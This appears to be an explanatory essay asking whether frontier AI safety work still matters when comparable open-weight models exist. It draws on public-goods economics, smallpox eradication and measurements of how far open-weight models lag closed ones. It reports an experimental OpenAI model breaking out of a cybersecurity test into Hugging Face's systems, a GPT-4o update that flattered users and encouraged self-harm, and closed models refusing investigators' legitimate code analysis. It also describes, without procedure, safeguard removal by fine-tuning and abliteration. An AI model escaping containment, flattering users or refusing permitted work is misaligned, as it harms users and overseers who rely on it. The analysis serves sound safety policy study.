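# Does Frontier Safety Work Matter When Comparable Open-Weight Models Exist?

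## The case that open-weight models make frontier safety work pointless

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that build these models also spend money and staff time on frontier safety work, which aims to keep the models from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, watch for abuse, restrict who may use the riskiest ones, help defenders prepare, and study how to control more capable successors. People dispute the value of this work because other developers publish models that are nearly as capable, and anyone can remove those models' protections.

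These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it answers a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, as are most of OpenAI's. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models of September 2026.

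People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This omission hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to adapt a model to a new purpose.

Nothing in these definitions stops an open-weight model from leading the field. In hacking ability, at least, none has done so yet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that the most capable models in its hacking tests had always been closed, with the leading open-weight ones four to seven months behind; the results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

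### What open weights offer

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close enough to the American frontier to set off a campaign in defence of open weights. The campaign's main document was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among its signatories. Many of them sell the chips, computing or software that open-weight models run on, so they have a commercial interest in defending open weights. But the benefits they describe are real, and the closed developers mostly acknowledge them.

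Open-weight models can protect privacy. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so no patient record has to leave the building. Independence from the provider may matter more in the long run. The developer of a closed model can alter it, raise its price or withdraw it, and a government can in effect do the same. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody could have switched off a model already on the customers' own servers. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open systems, points out a limit to this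 independence: users keep the copy they have but have no guarantee of a later version. The original developer may stop publishing or tighten the licence, and users without the training recipe cannot retrain the model from scratch on different data.

Open-weight models also help researchers. Some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights, which closed developers do not release, and AISI's own staff use open-weight models for this. Closed models can also refuse to help legitimate users at a bad moment. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. They completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model, according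 to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

Open-weight models also increase competition. Companies that would never train a large model can build on one, often for less than a closed model costs, and speakers of languages that the big developers neglect can adapt one. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Nobody knows precisely how large these gains are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect and had to reason by analogy from open-source software.

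### What publication makes permanent

Releasing a model's weights frees the user but also takes away the developer's means of correcting a mistake. While a company hosts a model, it can monitor usage, limit the number of requests, investigate and ban suspicious accounts, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a copy someone else has downloaded.

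A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show why this matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was soon being downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page, but every existing copy would have kept working.

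People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harm. Some safeguards are filters that screen requests and answers from outside the model, and a person who runs a private copy can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, so removing them takes some work. One method is fine-tuning, a short course of further training on new examples. Another, abliteration, changes the weights so that the model loses its ability to refuse. Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. Once one person has altered a model, anyone can pass on the copy, so others don't need to repeat the work.

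Cost still limits who can misuse the largest open-weight models. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework observes that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so well-resourced actors pose most of the danger. However, no developer controls that cost.

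Harm can also be unintentional. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded a model's safety training. When the original developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. Licences have not solved these problems. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms forbade it. Because nobody reports back to the developer of an open-weight model, the developer cannot tell whether there was little abuse or whether it simply did not see the abuse.

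Casper and colleagues divide what developers might still do into sixteen open research problems. Developers could keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the weights to resist tampering, test the kinds of altered models an attacker would make, release models in stages, and trace modified copies afterwards. Leaving out the data of a whole scientific field seems to work better than training a model to refuse harmful requests, although results vary with how carefully developers do it. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious.

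### The sceptical argument

Put these facts together and a bleak conclusion about the closed developers' efforts suggests itself. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An open-weight model of comparable ability to the leading closed models exists, or soon will.
2. Anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.
3. People who want to do harm will use that model.
4. So safeguards on closed models do not change what happens.
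5. So frontier safety work does not matter.

Several people have come close to making this argument. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere once models are freely available. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mcmurchie (2026) expects open equivalents of today's best closed models within a few years and expects people to crack them, however well the closed developers do their job. Neither goes as far as step 5, since Stoica's doubts are about limits on access and Mcmurchie wants more safety work, done faster.

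Reasoning like that in steps 1 to 4 has already influenced a developer's decision to release a model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The company released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. That is a judgement of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for this test keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, and each new release raises the baseline risk against which the next developer judges its own model.

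The first three premises are empirical, and their truth depends on how close "comparable" is and how soon "soon" is. Step 4 also requires premise 3 to hold for nearly everyone a closed model's safeguards would have stopped, including people who are lazy, impulsive or don't know how to run their own model.

Step 5 would not follow from step 4 even if the evidence for the first four steps were perfect. Step 4 is about safeguards against misuse, where a person wants to do harm and a model could help, but step 5 is about everything developers do for safety. To get from one to the other, the sceptic has to assume that the only purpose of frontier safety work is to prevent misuse.

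Few people who work on the subject would accept that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safer open-weight models as one heading among many. Tse and colleagues treat accidents separately from misuse, and they leave loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop) out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) goes further, arguing that the main danger comes from models that frontier companies run internally and have not released to anyone. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, which is a reason for some caution but does not invalidate the distinction.

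### Five products of safety work

Frontier safety work yields at least five things, and a rival's open-weight model does not bear on all of them in the same way.

The sceptical argument is about misuse safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable, for instance, declines to answer many questions about biology, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* attributes to the company's fear of bioterrorism.

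Safety work also makes models behave reliably in ordinary use, where the user means no harm and needs the model not to cause any. A faulty GPT-4o update flattered people and encouraged them to hurt themselves, although they were not trying to get round a filter. They were protected because somebody tested the model, noticed the fault and withdrew the update.

A capable model can also find weaknesses in defences before an attacker does. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such discoveries help even people who have never used the model that made them.

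Controlling the leading model is separate from controlling what users ask of it. The intruder at Hugging Face was an experimental model under test, not one that a criminal had downloaded. The company that built such a model is responsible for containing it, regardless of what anyone else has published.

Finally, developers produce methods and norms that others may adopt. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training models in modules, which may offer a way to make open-weight models safer. The framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI, for example, adapts a risk procedure written largely for developers who keep control of their models to suit those who give up that control. Closed developers, in turn, often adopt risk practices that began with open-weight models, according to an update on technical safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

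## Public goods that depend on the sum, the weakest or the best contribution

Whether one developer's safety work keeps its value when a rival publishes a less careful model depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Economists have studied the same problem in dykes, missile defences and vaccination campaigns, and the answer differs sharply among them.

All these are public goods, which means that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and that the providers cannot keep anyone from using them. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, gives star-gazing as an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If a town dims its lights, everyone there gets a better view of a meteor shower, including the people who left their own lights on. Those people are free riding, or enjoying a benefit without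 helping to provide it. If enough people do the same, the town stays bright, although they would all prefer it dark.

A government can overcome free riding by taxing its citizens to pay for public goods. Countries have no government above them, so they can supply public goods to one another only voluntarily, and they usually supply too little. AI developers are in a similar position wherever no law binds all of them.

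Safety work is only partly a public good. A company can charge its customers for a model that gives sound advice, so it has a commercial reason to build one, but it cannot charge the strangers who are protected when the model refuses to help plan an attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that the lines between kinds of goods are blurred and can move.

### Three formulas

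Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer questioned this in a 1983 article, "From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot". *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) retells his example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island whose inhabitants fear a rising sea. Each islander can build a dyke, but the sea floods the whole island once it comes over the lowest one, so raising any other dyke protects nobody. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to one of the original diagrams, states the rule that the amount available to everyone is the minimum of the individual contributions.

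Hirshleifer's opposite case is a city under missile attack. Several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and the city survives if any of them hits the missile. The city's safety depends on the best battery, and a poor one does not reduce it.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates all three cases with the walls of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined labour, their total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb it at the lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest wall matters.

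Write x for each party's contribution and G for the amount of the good that everyone gets. Then:

- for a summation good, G = Σx, the total of all contributions, sometimes with a weight on each;
- for a weakest-link good, G = min x, the smallest contribution;
- for a best-shot good, G = max x, the largest contribution.

Cuts in greenhouse gases are a summation good, because a one-tonne cut has the same effect on the climate wherever it is made. Barrett classes the fight against antibiotic resistance as a weakest-link good, because a resistant strain that develops in one careless country can spread to all the others. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, published under the same title, Anomaly (2009) mentions satellite navigation as a good that needs only one supplier. One country can launch the satellites, and people everywhere can use them to navigate.

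### The cases in between

Most real problems are less extreme, so economists, notably Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, added two intermediate types. In a weaker-link good, the lowest contributions matter most, but higher ones partly make up for them. In a better-shot good, the highest contributions matter most, but lower ones still add something.

A single formula contains all five types. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, write it, in slightly different letters, as

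G = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each w is the weight on one party's contribution, and ρ (rho) sets how well a strong contribution can make up for a weak one. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. When ρ is below 1, low contributions count for more, which gives the weaker-link case. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the minimum, because a negative power turns small numbers into large ones and the smallest contribution comes to dominate the calculation. For any negative ρ, a single contribution of zero brings G to zero. When ρ is above 1, high contributions count for more, and as ρ grows without limit, G approaches the maximum.

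### Four developers

In a hypothetical example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes how safe each of four AI developers' models is. Developers A, B, C and D score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and their models account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all use. D might publish an open-weight model that people mostly run with its safeguards removed.

The minimum is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9. The sum weighted by use is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. The table adds one example of each intermediate type, with the shares of use as weights. It also shows the effect of a small improvement by the safest or the least safe developer.

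| How the scores combine | Starting level | A improves by 0.05 | D improves by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (minimum) | 0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Weaker link (ρ = −1) | 0.46 | +0.005 | +0.085 |
| Summation (ρ = 1) | 0.73 | +0.02 | +0.005 |
| Better shot (ρ = 3) | 0.79 | +0.027 | +0.0001 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0 |

A's improvement raises the total by its full amount in the bottom row and does not change it in the top row. In the weaker-link row, D's improvement raises the total by more than 0.05, because D's very low score had been lowering the average of otherwise much higher scores.

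If A instead gives up on safety and falls to D's level of 0.1, the minimum does not change. The weighted sum drops from 0.73 to 0.41. The maximum drops only to 0.8, because B is nearly as safe as A was. So even for a best-shot good, the safest developer's work adds no more than its lead over the runner-up.

The weighted sum can also change when no developer changes anything. If users who make up 20 percentage points of the market move from A to D, the sum falls from 0.73 to 0.57, while the minimum and maximum stay the same.

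The sceptical argument about open-weight models rests on the assumption that all safety is a weakest-link good, the top row of the table, where nothing A does to its own model makes a difference. The argument is correct for goods of that kind but fails for any product of safety work that belongs in a lower row.

### Who does the work

The table takes the scores as given, but people choose how much effort to make, and the formula affects their choice. Varian, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, was thinking of programmers and system administrators who share a computer system. Each party i makes an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The chance P that it works rises with G, though each further unit of G adds less than the one before. The party's expected payoff is

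vᵢP(G) − cᵢxᵢ

A party whose effort counts in full keeps adding effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens where vᵢP′(G) = cᵢ. Here P′(G) is the gain in the chance of success from a little more G. This condition gives each party a target level of G, which is higher the more the party values success relative to the cost of its effort.

For example, suppose P is the square root of G, for G between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort reduces the payoff of the party making it by 1. A keen party that values success at 1 then has a target of 0.25, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success. A lukewarm party that values success at 0.8 has a target of 0.16, which gives a 40 per cent chance.

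If efforts add up, the keen party brings the total to 0.25. That already exceeds the lukewarm party's target, so the lukewarm party contributes nothing. Varian finds that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free rides. That party need not be the one with the lowest cost.

For a weakest-link good, effort above the other party's level is wasted, so each party matches the other up to its own target. The most they can reach is 0.16, the lukewarm party's target, but they may get stuck below it. If both build to 0.05, for example, neither gains by going higher alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Weakest-link goods have a range of these equilibria, from zero up to the lowest target.

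For a best-shot good, effort below the highest level is wasted, so only one party contributes. Varian expects this to be the keen party. Cornes and Hartley find that there can be several equilibria, each with a different party doing the work, and the example here has two. Suppose the lukewarm party has already built to 0.16, which gives the keen party a 40 per cent chance of success with no effort of its own. To raise that chance to 50 per cent, the keen party would have to build to 0.25 from scratch for a gain worth 0.10, so it does nothing. If efforts added up, it would need to contribute only the missing 0.09, and it would do so.

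| Type of good | Who contributes | Chance of success when each acts alone | Chance when they maximise their joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | the keen party only | 50% | 90% |
| Weakest link | both, equally | 40% at most | 45% |
| Best shot | one of them | 50% or 40% | 90% |

The last column counts the value of success to both parties, 1.8 in total. Even when they cooperate, improving a weakest-link good takes a lot of effort, because each unit of height requires one unit of effort from each party. But cooperation also adds less in that case. Hirshleifer reached the same general result in 1983, that undersupply is milder for a weakest-link good than for an ordinary sum, and worse for a best-shot good.

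Varian concludes that adding parties makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when the weakest link decides. If parties differ in how easily they can contribute, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy and someone who finds it very hard. Cornes and Hartley have a more pessimistic result for goods that are almost weakest-link. In one version of their example with identical players, everyone would do best if each contributed half of their income, but in equilibrium four players give a fifth each and ten players give an eleventh each. When all contribute the same amount, one player's extra effort raises the overall level of the good by only a fraction of that effort, and the fraction shrinks as the group grows.

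The order in which parties act also matters. If one party moves first and the others can see what it did, a weakest-link good reaches its best equilibrium, because the first party knows that the second will match any level up to the second party's own target. With a summation good, the first party can sometimes hold back and leave the work to the others, so the total is no higher than if everyone had moved at once. A race between AI developers complicates this further, because safety work may cause a developer to lose its lead.

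Varian also asks how courts could correct the shortfall. When efforts add up, it is enough to hold liable the party that could have prevented a failure most cheaply. With a weakest link, every party has to make the effort, so courts instead need a standard of due care, under which any party that falls short pays for the damage. The standard also sets which of the many possible levels of effort everyone should aim for.

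### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had volunteers play games of all three types. When the players took turns, the results closely matched the theory, which predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. When the players chose at the same time, the results showed only partial progress toward those predictions.

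The theory does not predict which weakest-link equilibrium a group will end up in. Hirshleifer expected the highest, since everybody prefers it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this. In the best-known experiment, published in 1990 by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in every round. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 for the round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. But a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every large group had fallen to 1. Pairs of players usually ended up both choosing 7.

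A textbook game that Brooks reproduces helps explain why group size matters so much. Each of two players can pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. Contributing is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to contribute. If there are ten players and all must contribute, small doubts about each player compound, so each of the other nine has to be about 93 per cent likely to contribute.

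Experimenters later got large groups to cooperate by starting with a small group and adding a few people at a time. This worked when the newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, but coordination broke down when they had not. Large groups can therefore avoid the low equilibrium, but the players who did so had good evidence about one another's behaviour, which competing companies often lack.

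### Smallpox

A single problem can contain more than one type of public good. Smallpox is an example because the world had the vaccine for well over a century before eradicating the disease.

Knowing how to make a vaccine is a best-shot good. Barrett gives the example of polio. Researchers in the United States developed two vaccines with American charitable money, and doctors then used them all over the world. Smallpox is another example. *The politics of smallpox eradication* (2015) traces the vaccine to a discovery by the English doctor Edward Jenner in 1796, which no other country had to repeat. A later vaccine that needed no cold storage also spread from its inventors to everyone, and according to the Center for Global Development, it made worldwide eradication a practical goal in the early 1950s.

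Eradication itself is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, derives the condition from epidemiology. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The disease dies out in a country once vaccination covers a share of at least

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

of the population. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is five-sixths, or 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, which Barrett writes as min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c, where each p is one country's vaccination rate. A very high rate in Sweden cannot make up for a low one in Ethiopia.

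In 1967 smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, although rich countries had already eliminated it at home. Barrett calculates in *Eradication versus control* that about $100 million in international funding brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, roughly 450 times the cost over the long run. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating. It would have gained far more than it spent even if it had provided all the international funding itself.

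Even with gains that large, how easy it is to cooperate depends on the last country that still has the disease. If that country would benefit from eliminating it after all the others have, each government needs only the assurance that the rest will do the same. If it would not benefit enough, someone has to pay or compel it. Its incentive may be weak, since its neighbours' vaccination already protects it from imported cases and it ignores what eradication is worth to everyone else. Barrett interprets the figures to mean that smallpox was the easy case and that the countries still infected had enough reason to act. Some of them, including India, had tried to eliminate the disease on their own but failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise.

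The smallpox campaign also needed money from richer countries, and any one of several could have supplied it. *Control and Eradication* (Miller, Barrett and Henderson) puts the annual budget of the intensified programme that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 1967 at $2.4 million. In the first seven years, extra cash donations from all donors together came to less than $200,000 a year. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would share the cost, and that no domestic group had a strong reason to lobby for the money. Sweden and other countries eventually provided the missing money, and in 1980 WHO's assembly announced that the disease was gone, but Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that the effort "very nearly failed".

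The theory predicted no free riding on funding, but historically there was plenty. The formulas also omit the remedy that worked, which was for strong contributors to raise the minimum by helping weak ones directly. In the four-developer example, A can't increase a weakest-link good by improving its own model, but it might increase it considerably by giving D a safety method that D is able and willing to use.

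### Where the formulas stop fitting

Each product of safety work, such as misuse safeguards or reliable behaviour in ordinary use, needs its own scores and its own formula for combining them. The same developer may rank first on one product and last on another.

For something to be a public good, people also have to agree that it is good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea to cover bans on cloning, which many people would not consider a benefit. The same caution applies to a model's refusals. Nearly everyone wants protection from a deliberate epidemic, but a novelist who is refused help with a violent scene may consider the safeguard a nuisance.

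A list of scores leaves out some differences between contributors. Anomaly points out that Monaco emits too little carbon to matter to the climate, whatever its government does. Similarly, a model too weak to help with a given attack can't be the weakest link, however poor its safeguards. Contributors may also not know one another's circumstances. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study weakest-link goods for which each party knows only its own costs. They find that even the best equilibrium falls short of what the parties could achieve.

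One party's contribution can change another's. Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution raise costs for their own industry, so some polluting production moves abroad. A developer that tightens its safeguards may similarly lose users to a laxer rival.

Brooks has a more basic objection to the island story. An islander can build a dyke around their own land, and then a neighbour's low dyke no longer matters to them. This works, though it takes some extra dyke: five side-lengths instead of four on a square island with two owners. Similarly, a bank that secures its own computers becomes a harder target for criminals with an unsafe model. The weakest link sets everyone's protection only where people cannot protect themselves separately.

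Unlike the sea, attackers also weigh the effort of an attack against what they could gain. Varian treats this in a separate model, where the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is a light burden for the defender relative to what is at stake, and a heavy one for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. A modest rise in the minimum may therefore deter many attackers or hardly any, depending on what the attack requires of them and what they hope to gain.

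Finally, a good can change type over time. With only one contributor, the sum, the minimum and the maximum are the same. While only one developer has a model capable of some dangerous task, any improvement to its safeguards increases protection against that task by the full amount. Once a second model can do the same task, the three measures can differ. If that model has open weights and somebody removes its safeguards, the minimum falls almost to zero, however good the first developer's safeguards are. The value of the first developer's safeguards against a determined attacker then depends heavily on how long it was the only developer with that capability.

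## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

In 2026, several groups measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Most of their results fall between two and seven months. The groups tested different abilities and counted the time in different ways.

### Lag and score gap

Open-weight models can be compared with closed ones by time or by ability. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. The score gap is the difference in measured ability between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on a given date.

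The time lag and the score gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best closed models gain one point a month on some test and the best open-weight model is eight months behind, so the score gap is eight points. If the closed models start gaining three points a month and the open-weight models follow four months behind, the lag halves but the score gap grows to twelve points. If the closed models' scores instead stay flat for a year before an open-weight model matches them, the score gap is zero and the lag is twelve months.

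For a specific danger, the time lag is usually more useful to know than the gap in scores. A model makes a given harm materially easier only above a certain level of ability, the capability threshold for that harm. Once an open-weight model has passed that threshold, a closed model's higher score hardly matters.

People also measure the lag either to the open-weight model's release or to the present. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag measured to that date was 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was then 31 points ahead, at 368.

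The relevant lag for defenders is the one at release, because it measures how long they had before anyone could download a model with that ability. The 93-day figure is more useful to someone choosing a model on December 3. A customer who wanted an American open-weight model had to accept a longer lag, because the best one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

### From test scores to months

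A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it goes out of date quickly. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, their scores bunch together at the top. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but they cannot compare its scores directly with the old ones. An index solves this by placing models from different years on one scale.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows its method from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), every model has an ability θ (theta) and every task has a difficulty δ (delta). The chance p that the model solves the task is

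p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50 per cent chance of success. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty therefore succeeds ten times for every failure, or 91 per cent of the time.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI fitted its general scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model with about the same ability and the release of the open-weight model.

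That last step is complicated because the closed frontier rises in jumps. On an index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released 256 days earlier, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released 153 days earlier. Its lag could therefore be given as either 256 or 153 days.

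For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This average includes the weeks when no new open-weight model appeared and the lag grew by a day each day.

The measured lag is shorter because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once it is not significantly behind. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores, to see how much the ranking depended on which scores it happened to have. An open-weight model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score in its main estimate, the average lag in the same data rose from four months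 to six. The four-month figure rests on a test that favours open-weight models, so it is better suited to cautious defensive planning than to supporting a claim that open-weight and closed models are equally good.

The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

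Epoch AI also keeps an index of hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. Epoch AI counted the six to seven months in October, but GLM-5.3 was already in use in August, so part of that lag is time that passed after its release.

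### One model with three lags

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the ability tested, as GLM-5.2 shows. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on June 16, 2026. CAISI considers GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model of its time, and both CAISI and the UK's AISI tested it within weeks.

AISI used two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days earlier.

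The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole company network. In the exercise AISI describes in most detail, the attacker must complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled. On average it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was 204 days older.

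AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI also has far fewer of these networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. But the long exercise is more relevant to a real attack, even though AISI's networks had no active defenders.

CAISI's hacking index also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, but on general ability CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore 131, 187 or 204 days behind, depending on the comparison. An index has to treat all tasks as measures of one underlying ability, so it averages out these differences.

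Z.ai itself rated GLM-5.2 more favorably, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, so by Z.ai's account the lag in coding was at most two months.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests

CAISI's detailed results, all in per cent, help to explain the disagreement with Z.ai.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
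| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on a browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

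The tests in the first two rows are too easy to reveal a difference between the models, so GLM-5.2's strong scores there don't show that it has caught up. The tests in the third and fourth rows both measure programming, but GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on one and 36 on the other.

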